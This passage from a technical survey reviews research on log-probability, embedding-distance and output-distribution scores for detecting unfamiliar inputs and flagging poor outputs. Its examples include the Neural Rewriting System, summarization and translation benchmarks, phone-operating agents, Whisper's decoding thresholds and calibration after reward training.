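Both systems generalized to deeper formulas much better than the Neural Data Router, a transformer designed for this kind of problem. FastNRS was more accurate than the NRS on deeply nested arithmetic when each system learned one task at a time, but the NRS was slightly better overall when each learned all four tasks together. In that joint setting, FastNRS nearly matched the NRS on Logic and ListOps, and both had consistently high accuracy on Logic formulas with up to 12 levels. The NRS's lead was somewhat larger on some of the deeper arithmetic and algebraic formulas.

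The researchers sorted the errors into three types:

| Error | NRS | FastNRS |
|---|---|---|
| The selected leaf does not occur in the formula | most of the Selector's errors | none |
| The selected leaf occurs but is malformed | rare | rare |
| The Solver gives a wrong value for a valid leaf | present | most of the errors |

FastNRS cannot make the first type of error, because it cuts its leaves directly out of the formula. Since malformed leaves are rare, most of its remaining errors occur when the Solver answers a valid leaf incorrectly. These wrong answers pass the check. The Arithmetic threshold accepts any answer with a joint probability of at least 0.135, so if the Solver gives 54 a probability of 0.6 and the correct answer, 64, a probability of 0.4, then 54 passes with a score of −0.51.

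The threshold is meant to detect invalid strings, not valid leaves with difficult multiplications. Training on all four tasks together reduced the Solver's errors in ListOps and Algebra but increased them in Arithmetic, which the researchers consider the Solver's hardest task.

The small number of malformed leaves could mean that the check works well, or that there are few bad outputs for it to reject. The paper contains no experiment that removes or varies the threshold θ while keeping everything else the same, and the thesis lists none either. The researchers did vary the width of the Selector's attention window and its number of layers.

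Two other results suggest that the check may contribute little. FastNRS's Selector made few or no errors when cutting formulas much longer than those in training, so there were probably few bad leaves to catch. Malformed leaves were also rare in the NRS, which uses the same Solver but has no threshold on its answers, though this is not a controlled comparison because the two Selectors differ. The researchers also report that FastNRS found at least one valid leaf in every pass, so the halting rule may never have been triggered during the tests.

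The reported accuracy also does not reflect one possible benefit of the check. A formula counts as solved only if the final value is exactly right, so a halt and a wrong value both count as errors, even though a halt is often preferable in practice. The paper does not report coverage or selective risk.

### Small error rates over many calls

A deep formula requires many calls to the Solver, and a single wrong value is usually enough to make the final result wrong. Let q be the probability that a call puts a wrong value into the formula. This is the Solver's error rate multiplied by the share of its errors that pass the check. If calls are independent, the probability that n calls are all right is

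(1 − q)ⁿ

With q = 0.1% and 60 calls, this is 0.999⁶⁰, or 0.94, so about one formula in 17 contains a wrong value. The effect is much stronger in deep formulas than in the shallow ones used for training:

| Wrong values accepted per call | All right after 7 operations (three levels) | All right after 63 operations (six levels) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 99.9% | 99.4% |
| 0.1% | 99.3% | 93.9% |
| 1% | 93.2% | 53.1% |

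Real errors are not fully independent. For instance, the same difficult leaf can occur several times in a formula. However, the probability of at least one error is at most nq, whatever the dependence between calls. With q = 0.1% and 63 operations, this bound is 6.3%.

Some wrong values don't affect the final result. If part of a Logic formula has the form (X AND False), it evaluates to False whatever the value of X, and a minimum in ListOps may not change if one of the larger numbers is wrong. Addition and subtraction always pass an error on, which may be one reason deeply nested arithmetic is harder.

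Later scores usually don't reveal an earlier mistake. If the Solver outputs 8 for (4+5), the example formula becomes (12+(3−8)). This is a valid formula with a familiar leaf, so the Solver can output −5 with near certainty, and the system ends with 7 instead of 6. FastNRS uses each score for only one decision. Adding up the scores of all the accepted outputs would measure uncertainty about the whole calculation, though the sum would also fall as formulas get longer.

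False rejections accumulate too. If the Solver always selects the most probable token, a correctly cut leaf gets the same score every time, so if the check rejects it once, it will reject it in every later pass. The system can still simplify the rest of the formula, but it eventually gets stuck on this leaf. With a false-rejection rate of 1% per leaf, the system would leave 47% of formulas with 63 operations unfinished. Finishing 99% of them would require a rate below about 0.016%, which helps explain why a modular system may need a very lenient threshold.

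Estimating such a low rate from a sample takes thousands of held-out scores, but this task is small enough to test every possible input instead. An arithmetic leaf consists of two integers from −99 to 99 and one of three operations, so there are about 119,000 possible leaves. The builders could run the Solver on all of them and count exactly how many correct answers each threshold rejects and how many wrong ones it accepts.

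Malformed leaves require a different test. Marra and colleagues regard it as an open research question when component guarantees extend to a whole system. The bound nq is a simple case where they do, but only if q was measured on the strings the Solver actually receives, including the Selector's mistakes. Here the system produces the unfamiliar strings itself, so its builders could generate deep formulas, compare the Selector's cuts with the correct ones, and measure how often the Solver's answers to wrong cuts pass the threshold.

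## Detecting shifted inputs: log-probability against distance in embedding space

Researchers test a score as an OOD detector by running one generator on fresh inputs from its training source and on inputs from other sources, then measuring how well the score separates the two groups. Several of these tests compare log-probability with scores based on the network's embeddings, the lists of numbers its layers compute for each token.

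### BBC articles, CNN articles and Reddit stories

Ren and colleagues ran tests of this kind in 2022 that later work still uses as a model. Their summarizer was trained on BBC articles with short summaries, and they treated five other collections as OOD. They call the two collections of news from other publishers near shifts, and the three collections of posts and conversations far shifts. To check this division, they measured how many short word sequences each collection shares with the BBC training articles. New BBC articles had an overlap of 7.3%.

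| Source of the inputs | Overlap with training articles | AUROC of perplexity | AUROC of relative distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN and *Daily Mail* articles | 6.2% | 0.424 | 0.958 |
| Articles from 38 publications | 5.3% | 0.665 | 0.962 |
| Reddit stories | 2.8% | 0.909 | 0.998 |
| Forum conversations | 2.7% | 0.800 | 0.993 |
| Chat dialogues | 1.2% | 0.851 | 0.998 |

Perplexity, which gives the same ranking as mean log-probability, worked fairly well on Reddit stories but was worse than chance on CNN and *Daily Mail* articles. Averaging perplexity over ten outputs, each generated with random parts of the network switched off, took ten times the computation. It raised the AUROC to 0.976 on Reddit stories, but only to 0.497 on the CNN and *Daily Mail* articles.

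The translation test used an English-to-French model trained on WMT15, a collection of sentence pairs from a 2015 translation workshop. The nine OOD sets included later news, legal and medical texts, the Koran, film subtitles and Reddit comments. Perplexity's AUROC ranged from 0.343 on information technology texts to 0.657 on the Koran, and was below 0.5 on six of the nine sets. Two tools for estimating translation quality did only slightly better, with AUROCs between 0.435 and 0.724.

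### Measuring distance from the training data

The last column of the table comes from a method that doesn't use the output probabilities. The system averages the embeddings from the encoder's final layer over all input tokens to get one vector z for the input. It can do the same for the output with the decoder's final layer.

Before the system goes into use, its builders compute these vectors for a large sample of training examples (10,000 for the summarizer) and fit a Gaussian, a bell curve in many dimensions. The Gaussian has a mean μ and a covariance matrix Σ, which records how much the vectors vary in each direction and how these variations are related. The distance of a new vector from the training data is then

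MD(z) = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)

This is the squared Mahalanobis distance. It is large only when training vectors rarely deviate that far from the mean in the same direction. Suppose the vectors have two independent components with mean 0 and standard deviations of 10 and 1. The squared distance is then 1 for the vector (10, 0) and 25 for (0, 5), although (10, 0) is further from the mean in Euclidean distance.

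*A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection* (2021) found that this distance often fails on near shifts in classification, and proposed subtracting a second distance. For generators, Ren and colleagues measure the second distance from a background Gaussian, which they fit to a broad collection of text from the web:

RMD(z) = MD(z) − MD₀(z)

Suppose a BBC article on an unusual subject has a distance of 900 from the BBC data and 950 from the background, while an ordinary CNN article has distances of 880 and 800. The plain distance makes the BBC article look more unfamiliar. The relative distance is −50 for the BBC article and 80 for the CNN article, which correctly ranks the CNN article as more unfamiliar. Subtracting the background distance cancels whatever would make a text unusual in any collection, much as the background model did for bacterial DNA in the likelihood-ratio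 method. The two methods are closely related because the logarithm of a Gaussian density is a constant minus half the Mahalanobis distance.

For outputs, the researchers fit the main Gaussian to the reference summaries in the training data and the background Gaussian to summaries that the model wrote for web pages. The background Gaussian therefore needs no reference summaries. The summaries of web pages also contain the model's typical failures on unfamiliar text, such as repetition, which increases the contrast with good summaries.

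The relative distance of the summaries detected all five shifts with an AUROC of at least 0.958. The plain distance of the summaries already reached 0.944 on the CNN and *Daily Mail* articles. The subtraction helped more with the articles' own embeddings, raising the AUROC on this collection from 0.651 to 0.828. In translation, the relative distance of the input had an AUROC between 0.798 and 0.969 on every set except the legal texts.

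The comparison somewhat favors the relative distance because it uses training examples, a background collection and the network's internal values, whereas perplexity needs only the probabilities of the output tokens. The choice of background collection mattered fairly little in the translation test, where switching between two collections of web text changed the AUROC of the input's relative distance by at most 0.05 on every set except the legal texts.

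If the builders have a background collection, they can also train a simple classifier to separate its embeddings from those of the training data. On summaries of CNN and *Daily Mail* articles, such a classifier reached 0.989, higher than the relative distance. However, it gave near and far shifts similar scores, whereas the relative distance placed other publishers' news between BBC articles and conversations. A system that should accept mild shifts needs a score that distinguishes them from large ones.

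Both distances assume that the embeddings roughly follow a Gaussian, which is often untrue. *Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025) found that the Mahalanobis distance worked much better for some image classifiers than for others, and connected this to large differences in the length of the feature vectors. Rescaling every vector to length one consistently improved detection across 44 models.

### Why near shifts are harder to detect

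A near shift usually moves the scores less than a far one. Suppose familiar scores follow a bell curve with standard deviation 1 and unfamiliar scores follow the same curve, centered lower. If the centers are 3 apart, the AUROC is 0.98 and FPR95 is 9%. If they are 1 apart, the AUROC is 0.76, which is still clearly better than chance, but FPR95 is 74%, so most near-shift inputs are accepted.

Some near-shift inputs may also be impossible to recognize. If 60% of the inputs from a new source look exactly like familiar ones, the best possible detector has an AUROC of 0.70, because it can only guess on that 60%.

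This limit does not explain why perplexity failed on CNN and *Daily Mail* articles. The simple classifier separated their embeddings from those of BBC articles with an AUROC of 0.997, so the summarizer's encoder did capture the difference. The difference probably had little effect on the output probabilities because summarizing a news article is much the same task whoever published it. A chat dialogue is a different kind of text, so it is more likely to lower the probabilities the summarizer assigns to its output.

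The legal texts in the translation test are an extreme case of a near shift. Every method failed to flag them, with a best AUROC of 0.511. The relative distance had an AUROC of 0.389 on the inputs, so legal sentences usually looked more typical of the training data than new sentences from the training source did.

Ren and colleagues compared vocabularies to find the reason. Of the distinct words in the legal texts, 48.8% also occurred in a sample of the training data, compared with 45.4% for held-out sentences from WMT15. The legal texts also shared more of their longer word sequences with the training data than any other OOD set. The training data probably contained a lot of similar official text.

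The model also translated the legal texts better than the held-out sentences, with a BLEU of 53.8 against 41.8. The benchmark counts accepting them as an error, but a translation service would have no reason to reject them. The label "OOD" here records which collection a sentence came from, which is sometimes a poor guide to how unfamiliar the sentence is to the model.

### Replacing the average with attention

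Averaging a text's token embeddings can erase the difference between familiar and unfamiliar text. Hofmann and colleagues illustrate this with two-token texts and two-dimensional embeddings. Familiar texts have one token near (1, 1) and one near (−1, −1), while unfamiliar texts have one near (−1, 1) and one near (1, −1). Both kinds average to about (0, 0), so no distance between averages can separate them.

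The AP-OOD method replaces the plain average with attention pooling, a weighted average whose weights depend on the tokens. It learns a set of vectors w. For each w, it gives token z a weight proportional to exp(β wᵀz), where β controls how strongly the weights favor the best-matching tokens, and then computes the weighted average of wᵀz over the text.

In the two-token example, let w = (1, 1) and β = 1. The familiar tokens have wᵀz values of 2 and −2, so their weights are 0.98 and 0.02, and their weighted average is about 1.93. Both unfamiliar tokens have a value of 0, so their weighted average is 0. AP-OOD also computes this average over all the training tokens together, which again gives 1.93, and squares the difference between it and each text's average. The squared difference is 0 for the familiar text and about 3.7 for the unfamiliar one. The full score sums these squared differences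 over all the learned vectors.

Training adjusts the vectors so that familiar texts have small differences, and a penalty keeps the vectors from shrinking to zero, which would make every difference small. Training does not change the generator. With β = 0, all tokens have equal weight and the method can reproduce the ordinary Mahalanobis distance.

Hofmann and colleagues repeated the summarization test without the forum conversations, because that dataset had since been retracted. They report FPR95, averaged over the four remaining collections:

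| Score | FPR95 without background data in training | FPR95 with 10,000 background texts |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 63.21% | – |
| Plain Mahalanobis distance of the article | 39.69% | – |
| Relative Mahalanobis distance of the article | – | 22.75% |
| Simple classifier on article embeddings | – | 0.97% |
| AP-OOD on article embeddings | 4.67% | 0.11% |
| AP-OOD on summary embeddings | 16.26% | 0.73% |

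The gain over the plain distance was largest on the CNN and *Daily Mail* articles, where FPR95 fell from 92% to 13%. The 4.67% figure depends a little on outside text, because the researchers used background examples to choose settings such as β. If background data is also available for training, the simple classifier from 2022 is nearly as good as AP-OOD on this benchmark. AP-OOD is therefore most useful when such data is scarce, for example in translation from a language with few speakers.

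Detecting shifted inputs remained difficult in translation. AP-OOD's average FPR95 was 70.37% on output embeddings, compared with 77.08% for perplexity and 84.28% for the plain Mahalanobis distance of the output. Even with 100,000 background examples, AP-OOD on input embeddings accepted 49% of the unfamiliar sentences. It again accepted nearly all the legal texts, with an FPR95 of 96%.

Perplexity did much better here than in the earlier translation test, although both models had the same architecture and learned from WMT15. The table gives the AUROC in both studies:

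| Unfamiliar sentences | Perplexity, 2022 | Perplexity, 2026 | Relative distance of input, 2022 | Relative distance of input, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information technology | 0.343 | 0.913 | 0.959 | 0.882 |
| Subtitles | 0.359 | 0.913 | 0.969 | 0.910 |
| Medical texts | 0.363 | 0.731 | 0.840 | 0.672 |
| Legal texts | 0.392 | 0.451 | 0.389 | 0.301 |
| News from 2014 | 0.570 | 0.592 | 0.798 | 0.848 |
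| Koran | 0.657 | 0.718 | 0.957 | 0.962 |

Hofmann and colleagues argue that perplexity suits translation better than summarization because a sentence has fewer good translations than an article has good summaries, so the probability is split among fewer outputs. This may explain why results differ between the two tasks, but not why they differ between two translation models. The 2022 model trained for two million steps and the 2026 model for 100,000, with different optimization methods. Longer training may have made the earlier model more confident on unfamiliar text, but no experiment has isolated the cause. Results for the relative distance changed far less between the two models, so a builder can rely on published results for it with somewhat more confidence.

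A further test scored each input by its perplexity under Pythia-160M, a small language model, so the score depends on p(x), not p(y | x). Perplexity had an average AUROC of 0.776, compared with 0.678 for the plain Mahalanobis distance and 0.867 for AP-OOD. It detected Twitter posts almost perfectly (0.992) but was no better than chance on companies' annual reports (0.483).

For large general-purpose models, it is hard even to decide what should count as OOD, because developers often keep the training data secret, the data covers a very wide range of subjects, and training has several phases that use different data.

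### Using the whole output distribution

Embedding methods require access to the network's hidden states, which companies that offer a model through an API rarely give. Darrin, Piantanida and Colombo (2022), in *RAINPROOF*, therefore developed detectors that use only output probabilities. Unlike the sequence log-probability, which uses only the probabilities of the selected tokens, their scores use the probability of every token in the vocabulary at each step.

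The simplest version measures how far each distribution p is from the uniform distribution, in which every token is equally probable, and averages the result over the output. One of its measures is the Rényi divergence, which for a vocabulary of V tokens is

D(p) = log V + (1/(α − 1)) log Σᵢ pᵢᵅ

A small α gives more influence to improbable tokens. Suppose V is 1,000, α is 0.5 and the selected token has a probability of 0.6. If one other token has the remaining 0.4, the divergence is 6.2. If 400 other tokens share the 0.4 equally, the divergence is 1.7. The log-probability of the selected token is −0.51 in both cases, so a score based on it would not distinguish them.

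The paper is unclear about whether a large or a small divergence suggests an OOD input. Its formula implies a large one, but the paper describes the score as the model's uncertainty, which is greatest when the divergence is small. Low likelihood indicated OOD inputs in the same experiments, so a small divergence probably did too.

Another version averages the distributions over all steps of an output, does the same for each training example in a reference set, and measures the divergence between the output's average and the most similar reference average. Enlarging the set beyond about 1,200 examples made little difference.

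Darrin and colleagues tested four kinds of shift. They gave translation models a closely related language, such as Catalan instead of Spanish or Afrikaans instead of Dutch. They also gave translation models texts from other fields, such as medicine and parliamentary debates. A chatbot trained on task-oriented dialogues received other kinds of conversation, such as meetings. Finally, BLOOMZ, a large multilingual model whose developers had not specifically trained it on German, had to translate German. The AUROCs were:

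| Unfamiliar inputs | Mean log-probability | Divergence from uniform | Divergence from references | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Related language | 0.78 | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| Different field | 0.73 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.78 |
| Different kind of dialogue | 0.65 | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| German, for BLOOMZ | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.66 |

The mean log-probability had the lowest AUROC in every row, but the divergence from uniform shows that output probabilities can contain much more information about a shift than it captures. The better of the two new scores also beat the Mahalanobis distance in every row, by 0.02 to 0.08. The results for BLOOMZ are much weaker, which suggests that success with small specialized translators may not carry over to large general models.

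The researchers also set thresholds that let through about 80% of familiar inputs, because even carefully prepared training sets can contain many outliers. The mean log-probability then rejected 65% of the sentences in a related language, but only 24% of those from a different field. It also rejected 19% of the familiar sentences, so it was barely better than random rejection at detecting a change of field. The divergence from uniform rejected 83% of the sentences in a related language.

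This kind of detector takes little computation. Comparing an output with the uniform distribution took about 2 milliseconds, and comparing it with the reference set took about 90. But the detector needs the full distribution at each step, so an interface that returns only the selected token's probability is not enough.

### Agents that operate phones and computers

Short, standardized outputs are a harder case for the score. *GEM* (Wu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that operate a phone or computer. At each step, the agent receives an instruction and a screenshot and writes one command, such as clicking at certain coordinates, typing text or scrolling up. An agent that misreads an unfamiliar screen could, for example, reset the phone.

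Qwen2-VL-7B, a model that processes images and text, was trained on a dataset of tasks from more than 70 Android apps. Everything from eight other datasets counted as out-of-distribution. Four of these datasets covered phones, two desktop computers and two web browsers.

One baseline was top-k confidence, for which the agent generates k candidate commands, computes the joint probability of each and uses the highest as the score. This score estimates the probability of the most probable output, which G-NLL also approximates. The alternative in the table below is the distance between an input's embedding and the average training embedding, at whichever layer worked best.

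| Unfamiliar data | AUROC of top-k confidence | AUROC of embedding distance | FPR95 of top-k confidence | FPR95 of embedding distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone | 0.67 | 0.76 | 85% | 49% |
| Desktop computer | 0.58 | 0.90 | 94% | 46% |
| Web browser | 0.57 | 0.90 | 94% | 32% |

Inputs from computers and browsers were easier to detect with embedding distance than other phone data was, as expected for far shifts. With top-k confidence, the other phone data was easier to detect. Wu and colleagues attribute the weakness of top-k confidence to the outputs, which barely differ between familiar and unfamiliar inputs. For example, a command to scroll up looks the same on any device, and an agent may write it with equal confidence on a phone and on a desktop screen.

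These figures call for some caution. The researchers chose the best layer by its AUROC on validation data, an advantage that top-k confidence did not have. They also report an entropy baseline, computed over the candidate outputs, whose AUROCs exactly match those of top-k confidence on all three platforms. Two different scores are unlikely to match this closely by chance, so at least one set of results may contain an error.

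The paper's own method, GEM, starts from the same distances to the average training embedding. These distances form several clusters, so GEM fits a mixture of bell curves to them and accepts an input if its distance lies within three standard deviations of any curve's center. GEM classified every input correctly in five of the eight comparisons, and its lowest accuracy was 89.5%. In a separate experiment, the agent passed the inputs that GEM rejected to GPT-4o, a larger model, and the share of correct steps rose from 49% to 59%.

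GEM worked much less well with some other models. With two versions of the agent OS-Atlas, GEM's accuracy on phone data was only 33%. OS-Atlas had been trained on most of the phone datasets in an earlier phase, so these inputs were not really new to it.

The perfect results may also come from differences in format between datasets, rather than from an ability to recognize tasks beyond the agent's competence. Datasets can differ in screen size, language and the wording of instructions, and an embedding may reflect all of these. A stricter test would leave a few apps out of the training data and use their screens as the OOD inputs, so that familiar and unfamiliar cases have the same format.

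## Withholding poor text: translation, summaries and language-model answers

A system can also use log-probability to look for bad outputs directly, even when the input is familiar. Some of the strongest evidence that this works comes from translation, where a generator very occasionally writes a fluent sentence that has little or nothing to do with its input.

### Rare hallucinations in translation

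Guerreiro, Voita and Martins (2022), in *Looking for a Needle in a Haystack*, trained a German-to-English model on two thirds of a collection of 5.8 million sentence pairs. They removed badly matched pairs from the remaining third and had the model translate the roughly 1.3 million sentences left. These came from the same source as the training data, and the researchers added no artificial noise, so serious failures were about as rare as in ordinary use.

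A translation counts as a hallucination here if its content is detached from the source sentence. In one fully detached hallucination, the model was given a German sentence about cell phones that can do nearly everything except laundry and vacuuming, and it produced "The staff were very friendly and helpful." A strongly detached hallucination keeps some link to the source, as when a complaint about the price of bus and subway tickets in Stockholm became a description of a hotel near Stockholm's train station. An oscillatory hallucination repeats words or phrases that the source does not repeat.

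Nobody could check 1.3 million translations by hand, so the researchers used several detectors to select candidates. For each detector, they took the 250 worst-scoring translations and another 250 from the lowest 0.4% of its scores (about 5,000 translations). Professional translators then labelled the 3,415 selected translations. They judged 2,048 to be correct and found lesser errors in 1,073. The other 294 were hallucinations, of which 118 were fully detached, 90 strongly detached and 86 oscillatory.

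Seq-Logprob, the mean log-probability, was the best detector that needed no human reference translation. With a cut-off near the 0.4th percentile, it did about as well as COMET, a trained quality measure that compares each translation with a human reference. A version of COMET that works without the reference found less than half as many hallucinations. It recognized ordinary translation errors well but often rated hallucinations no worse than those errors, possibly because the training data for quality measures contains few such extreme failures.

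Seq-Logprob was weaker on oscillatory hallucinations, probably because repetition raises the mean log-probability, and both versions of COMET detected them better. A simple rule that counts repeated four-word phrases caught 32 of the 86 oscillatory hallucinations and flagged no other translations. Guerreiro and colleagues suggest flagging a translation if either Seq-Logprob or the reference-free version of COMET gives it a low score.

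At least one detector helped select each of the 294 hallucinations, so a fluent hallucination that every detector scored as normal would be missing. The results therefore show how the detectors compare, but not what share of all hallucinations Seq-Logprob catches. The study also covers only one language pair and one fairly small model.

The researchers computed the cut-off from all the held-out translations, but a sample of 10,000 gave very similar results. They recommend estimating it from clean examples in the intended domain, and rejecting a larger share of outputs if missing a hallucination would have serious consequences.

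### Rewriting flagged translations

Withholding every flagged translation would discard many good ones. In a random sample of 200 translations flagged by Seq-Logprob, 33% were correct. Guerreiro and colleagues therefore tried to replace flagged translations instead of withholding them.

For each one, the model generated ten new translations with random parts of the network switched off, and the system kept the one that the reference-free version of COMET scored highest. Translators then judged the replacements. The share of correct translations rose to 85%, and the hallucination rate fell to about a third of its earlier level. Nearly all the previously correct translations remained correct.

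A slightly altered copy of the same network could translate most of the sentences that had produced hallucinations, so those hallucinations did not come from a lasting inability to translate the sentences. Fully detached hallucinations were the hardest to repair. Many of them contained long strings of words that were frequent in the training data, which may explain why the altered networks often produced them too.

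The reference-free version of COMET worked well for choosing among ten translations of one sentence, although it had been poor at finding hallucinations. Choosing among these is probably easier than comparing translations of thousands of different sentences. Choosing by Seq-Logprob gave slightly worse results.

This kind of repair takes little computation when the system flags few outputs. If it flags 0.4% of sentences and generates ten more translations for each, it generates only 4% more translations overall.

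### Ranking summaries by quality

Ren and colleagues' summarization experiments were a harder test, because the inputs came from several sources and the score had to rank outputs across the whole range of quality. Their summarizer, trained on BBC articles, produced 100 summaries for each of four collections: BBC articles, CNN and *Daily Mail* articles, Reddit stories and chat dialogues. Three people rated each summary from 1 to 5, and Ren and colleagues used the median.

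They measured agreement between scores and ratings with Kendall's rank correlation, which is the share of summary pairs that the score and the raters order the same way minus the share they order differently. For BBC articles, perplexity had a correlation of 0.256 with quality, so it ordered about 63% of pairs as the raters did, ignoring ties. For chat dialogues, the correlation was 0.068, or about 53% of pairs, which is close to chance.

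The researchers then combined perplexity with the relative Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an embedding lies from the training data compared with general web text. Their simplest method converts each score to a percentile rank and adds the two ranks. Suppose summary A is at the 30th percentile for perplexity and the 90th for distance, and summary B is at the 60th for perplexity and the 20th for distance. The totals are 120 and 80, so the system rejects A first, whereas perplexity alone would reject B first.

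| Score | Correlation with ratings, BBC articles | Correlation with ratings, all four collections |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.256 | 0.300 |
| Relative distance of the summary | 0.053 | 0.385 |
| Sum of both percentile ranks | 0.250 | 0.415 |
| Separate model that checks the summary against the article | 0.337 | 0.381 |

Distance is almost no help in telling which BBC summary is better, but it ranks the combined set better than perplexity does, probably because it separates the collections and the summarizer did worse on the unfamiliar ones. Pooling the collections also raises perplexity's correlation with quality above its level on BBC articles alone, even though perplexity is nearly useless within the dialogues. Combining the two scores keeps most of perplexity's signal for familiar articles and also captures the difference between collections.

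The results for translation were similar but the gain was smaller. On all the data, perplexity had a correlation of 0.286 with an automatic measure of quality, and adding the distance of the input raised it to 0.361.

### The quality-versus-abstention curve

A rank correlation gives equal weight to every pair of outputs, but a system that abstains mainly needs to find the worst ones. Ren and colleagues therefore also plot average quality against the abstention rate. For each rate α, they remove the fraction α of outputs with the most suspicious scores and average the quality of the rest. The plot shows the trade-off between selective risk and coverage, with graded quality in place of right and wrong answers.

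Suppose five summaries have ratings of 5, 4, 4, 2 and 1, so the average is 3.2. A score that ranks the summaries perfectly removes the 1 first, which raises the average to 3.75 at an abstention rate of 20%. It then removes the 2, which raises the average to 4.33 at 40%. Random removal leaves the average at about 3.2, and a score that removes the 5 first lowers it to 2.75.

In the experiments, the combined scores gave the highest quality at almost every abstention rate in both tasks. For summaries, distance alone was better than perplexity alone at nearly all rates. For translation, perplexity was better until the system rejected about 65% of outputs, and distance was better above that rate. A translation service that rejects only a few percent of its outputs would therefore do better with perplexity if it could use only one of the two.

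The combined score removed summaries of Reddit stories and chat dialogues first. It kept nearly all the summaries of BBC, CNN and *Daily Mail* articles until the abstention rate passed 30%. In translation, it removed the familiar sentences and the well-translated legal texts last.

The curve depends on the mix of inputs. If a third of the inputs are dialogues with poor summaries, a score that only separates dialogues from other inputs will produce a good curve. The same score would be of little use in a system that receives only news articles.

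### Why the two studies are compatible

Guerreiro and colleagues found log-probability to be the best available detector, while Ren and colleagues found it unreliable on unfamiliar inputs. One difference between the studies is the kind of failure they examined. Log-probability can be very low for a few extreme failures and still be a poor guide to whether a summary is mediocre or good. Even on BBC articles, its correlation with summary quality was a modest 0.256.

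The other difference is the source of the inputs, which a third study suggests matters even for severe hallucinations. In *Understanding and Detecting Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation via Model Introspection*, Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2023) gave translation models text from outside their training domain. A German-to-English model trained largely on news received European Union legislation, and an English-to-Chinese model received transcripts of TED talks. When used to separate detached hallucinations from other translations, the models' own probability scores had an AUROC of 0.377 for German-to-English and 0.498 for English-to-Chinese.

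Xu and colleagues read the outputs and found that some faithful translations scored low because they contained rare words, while some hallucinations scored high because they consisted mostly of common words. Unfamiliar text contains more rare words, so good translations of it can score lower than bad ones.

Their threshold also transferred badly. They had tuned it on sentences with artificial changes, such as misspellings and inserted words. It caught only 3.4% of the hallucinations for German. It caught 92% for English, but only by flagging roughly 290 of the 408 translations.

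These test sets were harder than ordinary traffic because the researchers selected most of the translations for low quality, so the score often had to separate hallucinations from other bad translations. A small classifier that used each source word's contribution to each output word still reached AUROCs of 0.914 and 0.965. When the models hallucinated, they tended to rely on the same few source words from step to step.

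Methods that work on unfamiliar text can fail on familiar text. Earlier researchers had detected hallucinations under domain shift by looking for translations that barely overlapped with the reference. When Guerreiro and colleagues applied that rule to their 1.3 million familiar sentences, it flagged only two.

### Whisper's rule for speech

Whisper, OpenAI's 2022 speech recognizer, uses a log-probability threshold in its standard decoding procedure, which *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (2022) describes. Whisper transcribes long recordings in windows of up to 30 seconds, and a bad transcript in one window can harm the next.

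It first decodes each window at temperature 0, which means that it does not sample at random. It then checks the result in two ways:

- The mean log-probability must be at least −1, which corresponds to a geometric mean of 0.37 per token.
- The gzip compression ratio, which is the size of the text divided by its size after compression, must be at most 2.4.

If either check fails, Whisper decodes the window again at temperature 0.2, then 0.4, and so on up to 1.0. Repetitive text compresses very well, so the compression check addresses the weakness that Guerreiro and colleagues found in Seq-Logprob.

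Whisper uses the same threshold of −1 to recognize silence. The model estimates the probability that a window contains no speech, but this estimate alone was not reliable enough, so Whisper treats a window as silent only if this probability is above 0.6 and the mean log-probability is below −1.

The paper tested these steps by adding them one at a time and measuring the word error rate on seven sets of long recordings. Word error rate is the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words in the correct transcript.

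| Decoding procedure | Average word error rate |
|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 11.0% |
| With beam search | 10.6% |
| With retries at higher temperatures | 10.6% |
| With the silence rule | 10.2% |

Adding the retries did not change the reported error rate on any of the seven sets, so the evidence for the retry rule is weak. However, an average error rate may not show a rare but serious failure that the retries prevent. The silence rule, which combines log-probability with a second signal, made a clear difference.

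OpenAI still offered this mechanism in late 2026. According to its developer reference page *Create transcription*, setting the temperature to 0 lets the model raise it automatically using log-probability. For Whisper, the service can return each segment's mean log-probability, compression ratio and no-speech probability, so users can apply their own stricter thresholds.

Some newer transcription models can return the log-probability of each token. In one example, a caller says, "Hey, my knee is hurting and I want to see the doctor tomorrow ideally." The mean log-probability is about −0.1, and the words "Hey" and "ideally" account for 96% of the sum. The model was almost certain of "knee", "doctor" and "tomorrow", the words that matter most to a clinic.

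Recordings without speech remain a problem. *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (2025) found that Whisper produced text in 40.3% of about 301,000 runs on such recordings. Only 9.1% of these hallucinations contained loops, so a check for repetition would miss most of them. Many were stock phrases, like the summarizer's copyright notice, and 1,270 different outputs accounted for two thirds of the hallucinations. A list of known phrases could therefore catch many that a probability threshold accepts.

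*Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (2026) used the default thresholds of −1 and 0.6 to decide which outputs on non-speech recordings counted as hallucinations. By this measure, the small version of Whisper hallucinated on 72.6% of the test recordings and the large one on 86.8%, which suggests that the silence rule often fails on noise.

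Hallucinations are much rarer in recordings of people talking. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) cites an earlier finding that about 1% of Whisper's transcripts contain unsupported content, and that the rate is higher for recordings with long pauses.

### Language models after post-training

A general-purpose language model first learns to predict text. Post-training then teaches it to follow instructions and to give answers that people prefer or that pass an automatic check. This second phase can change what the model's probabilities mean.

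Predicting text rewards calibration, because the usual loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the actual frequencies. Training with rewards has a different aim. In the form that Davidov and colleagues use, it maximizes the expected reward minus a penalty, weighted by β, for moving away from a reference model, which is usually the model before this training. The best possible result is

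π(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β)

where π_ref is the reference model, π is the trained one, and r(x, y) is the reward that the model can expect for answer y.

Suppose the model cannot tell which of two answers is right, but answer A is right in 60% of such cases. A calibrated reference model gives A a probability of 0.6. If a right answer earns 1 point, the expected rewards are 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B. With β = 0.1, the trained model gives A a probability of 0.92, although A is still right only 60% of the time. If A is right in 90% of cases, its probability rises from 0.9 to 0.99996.

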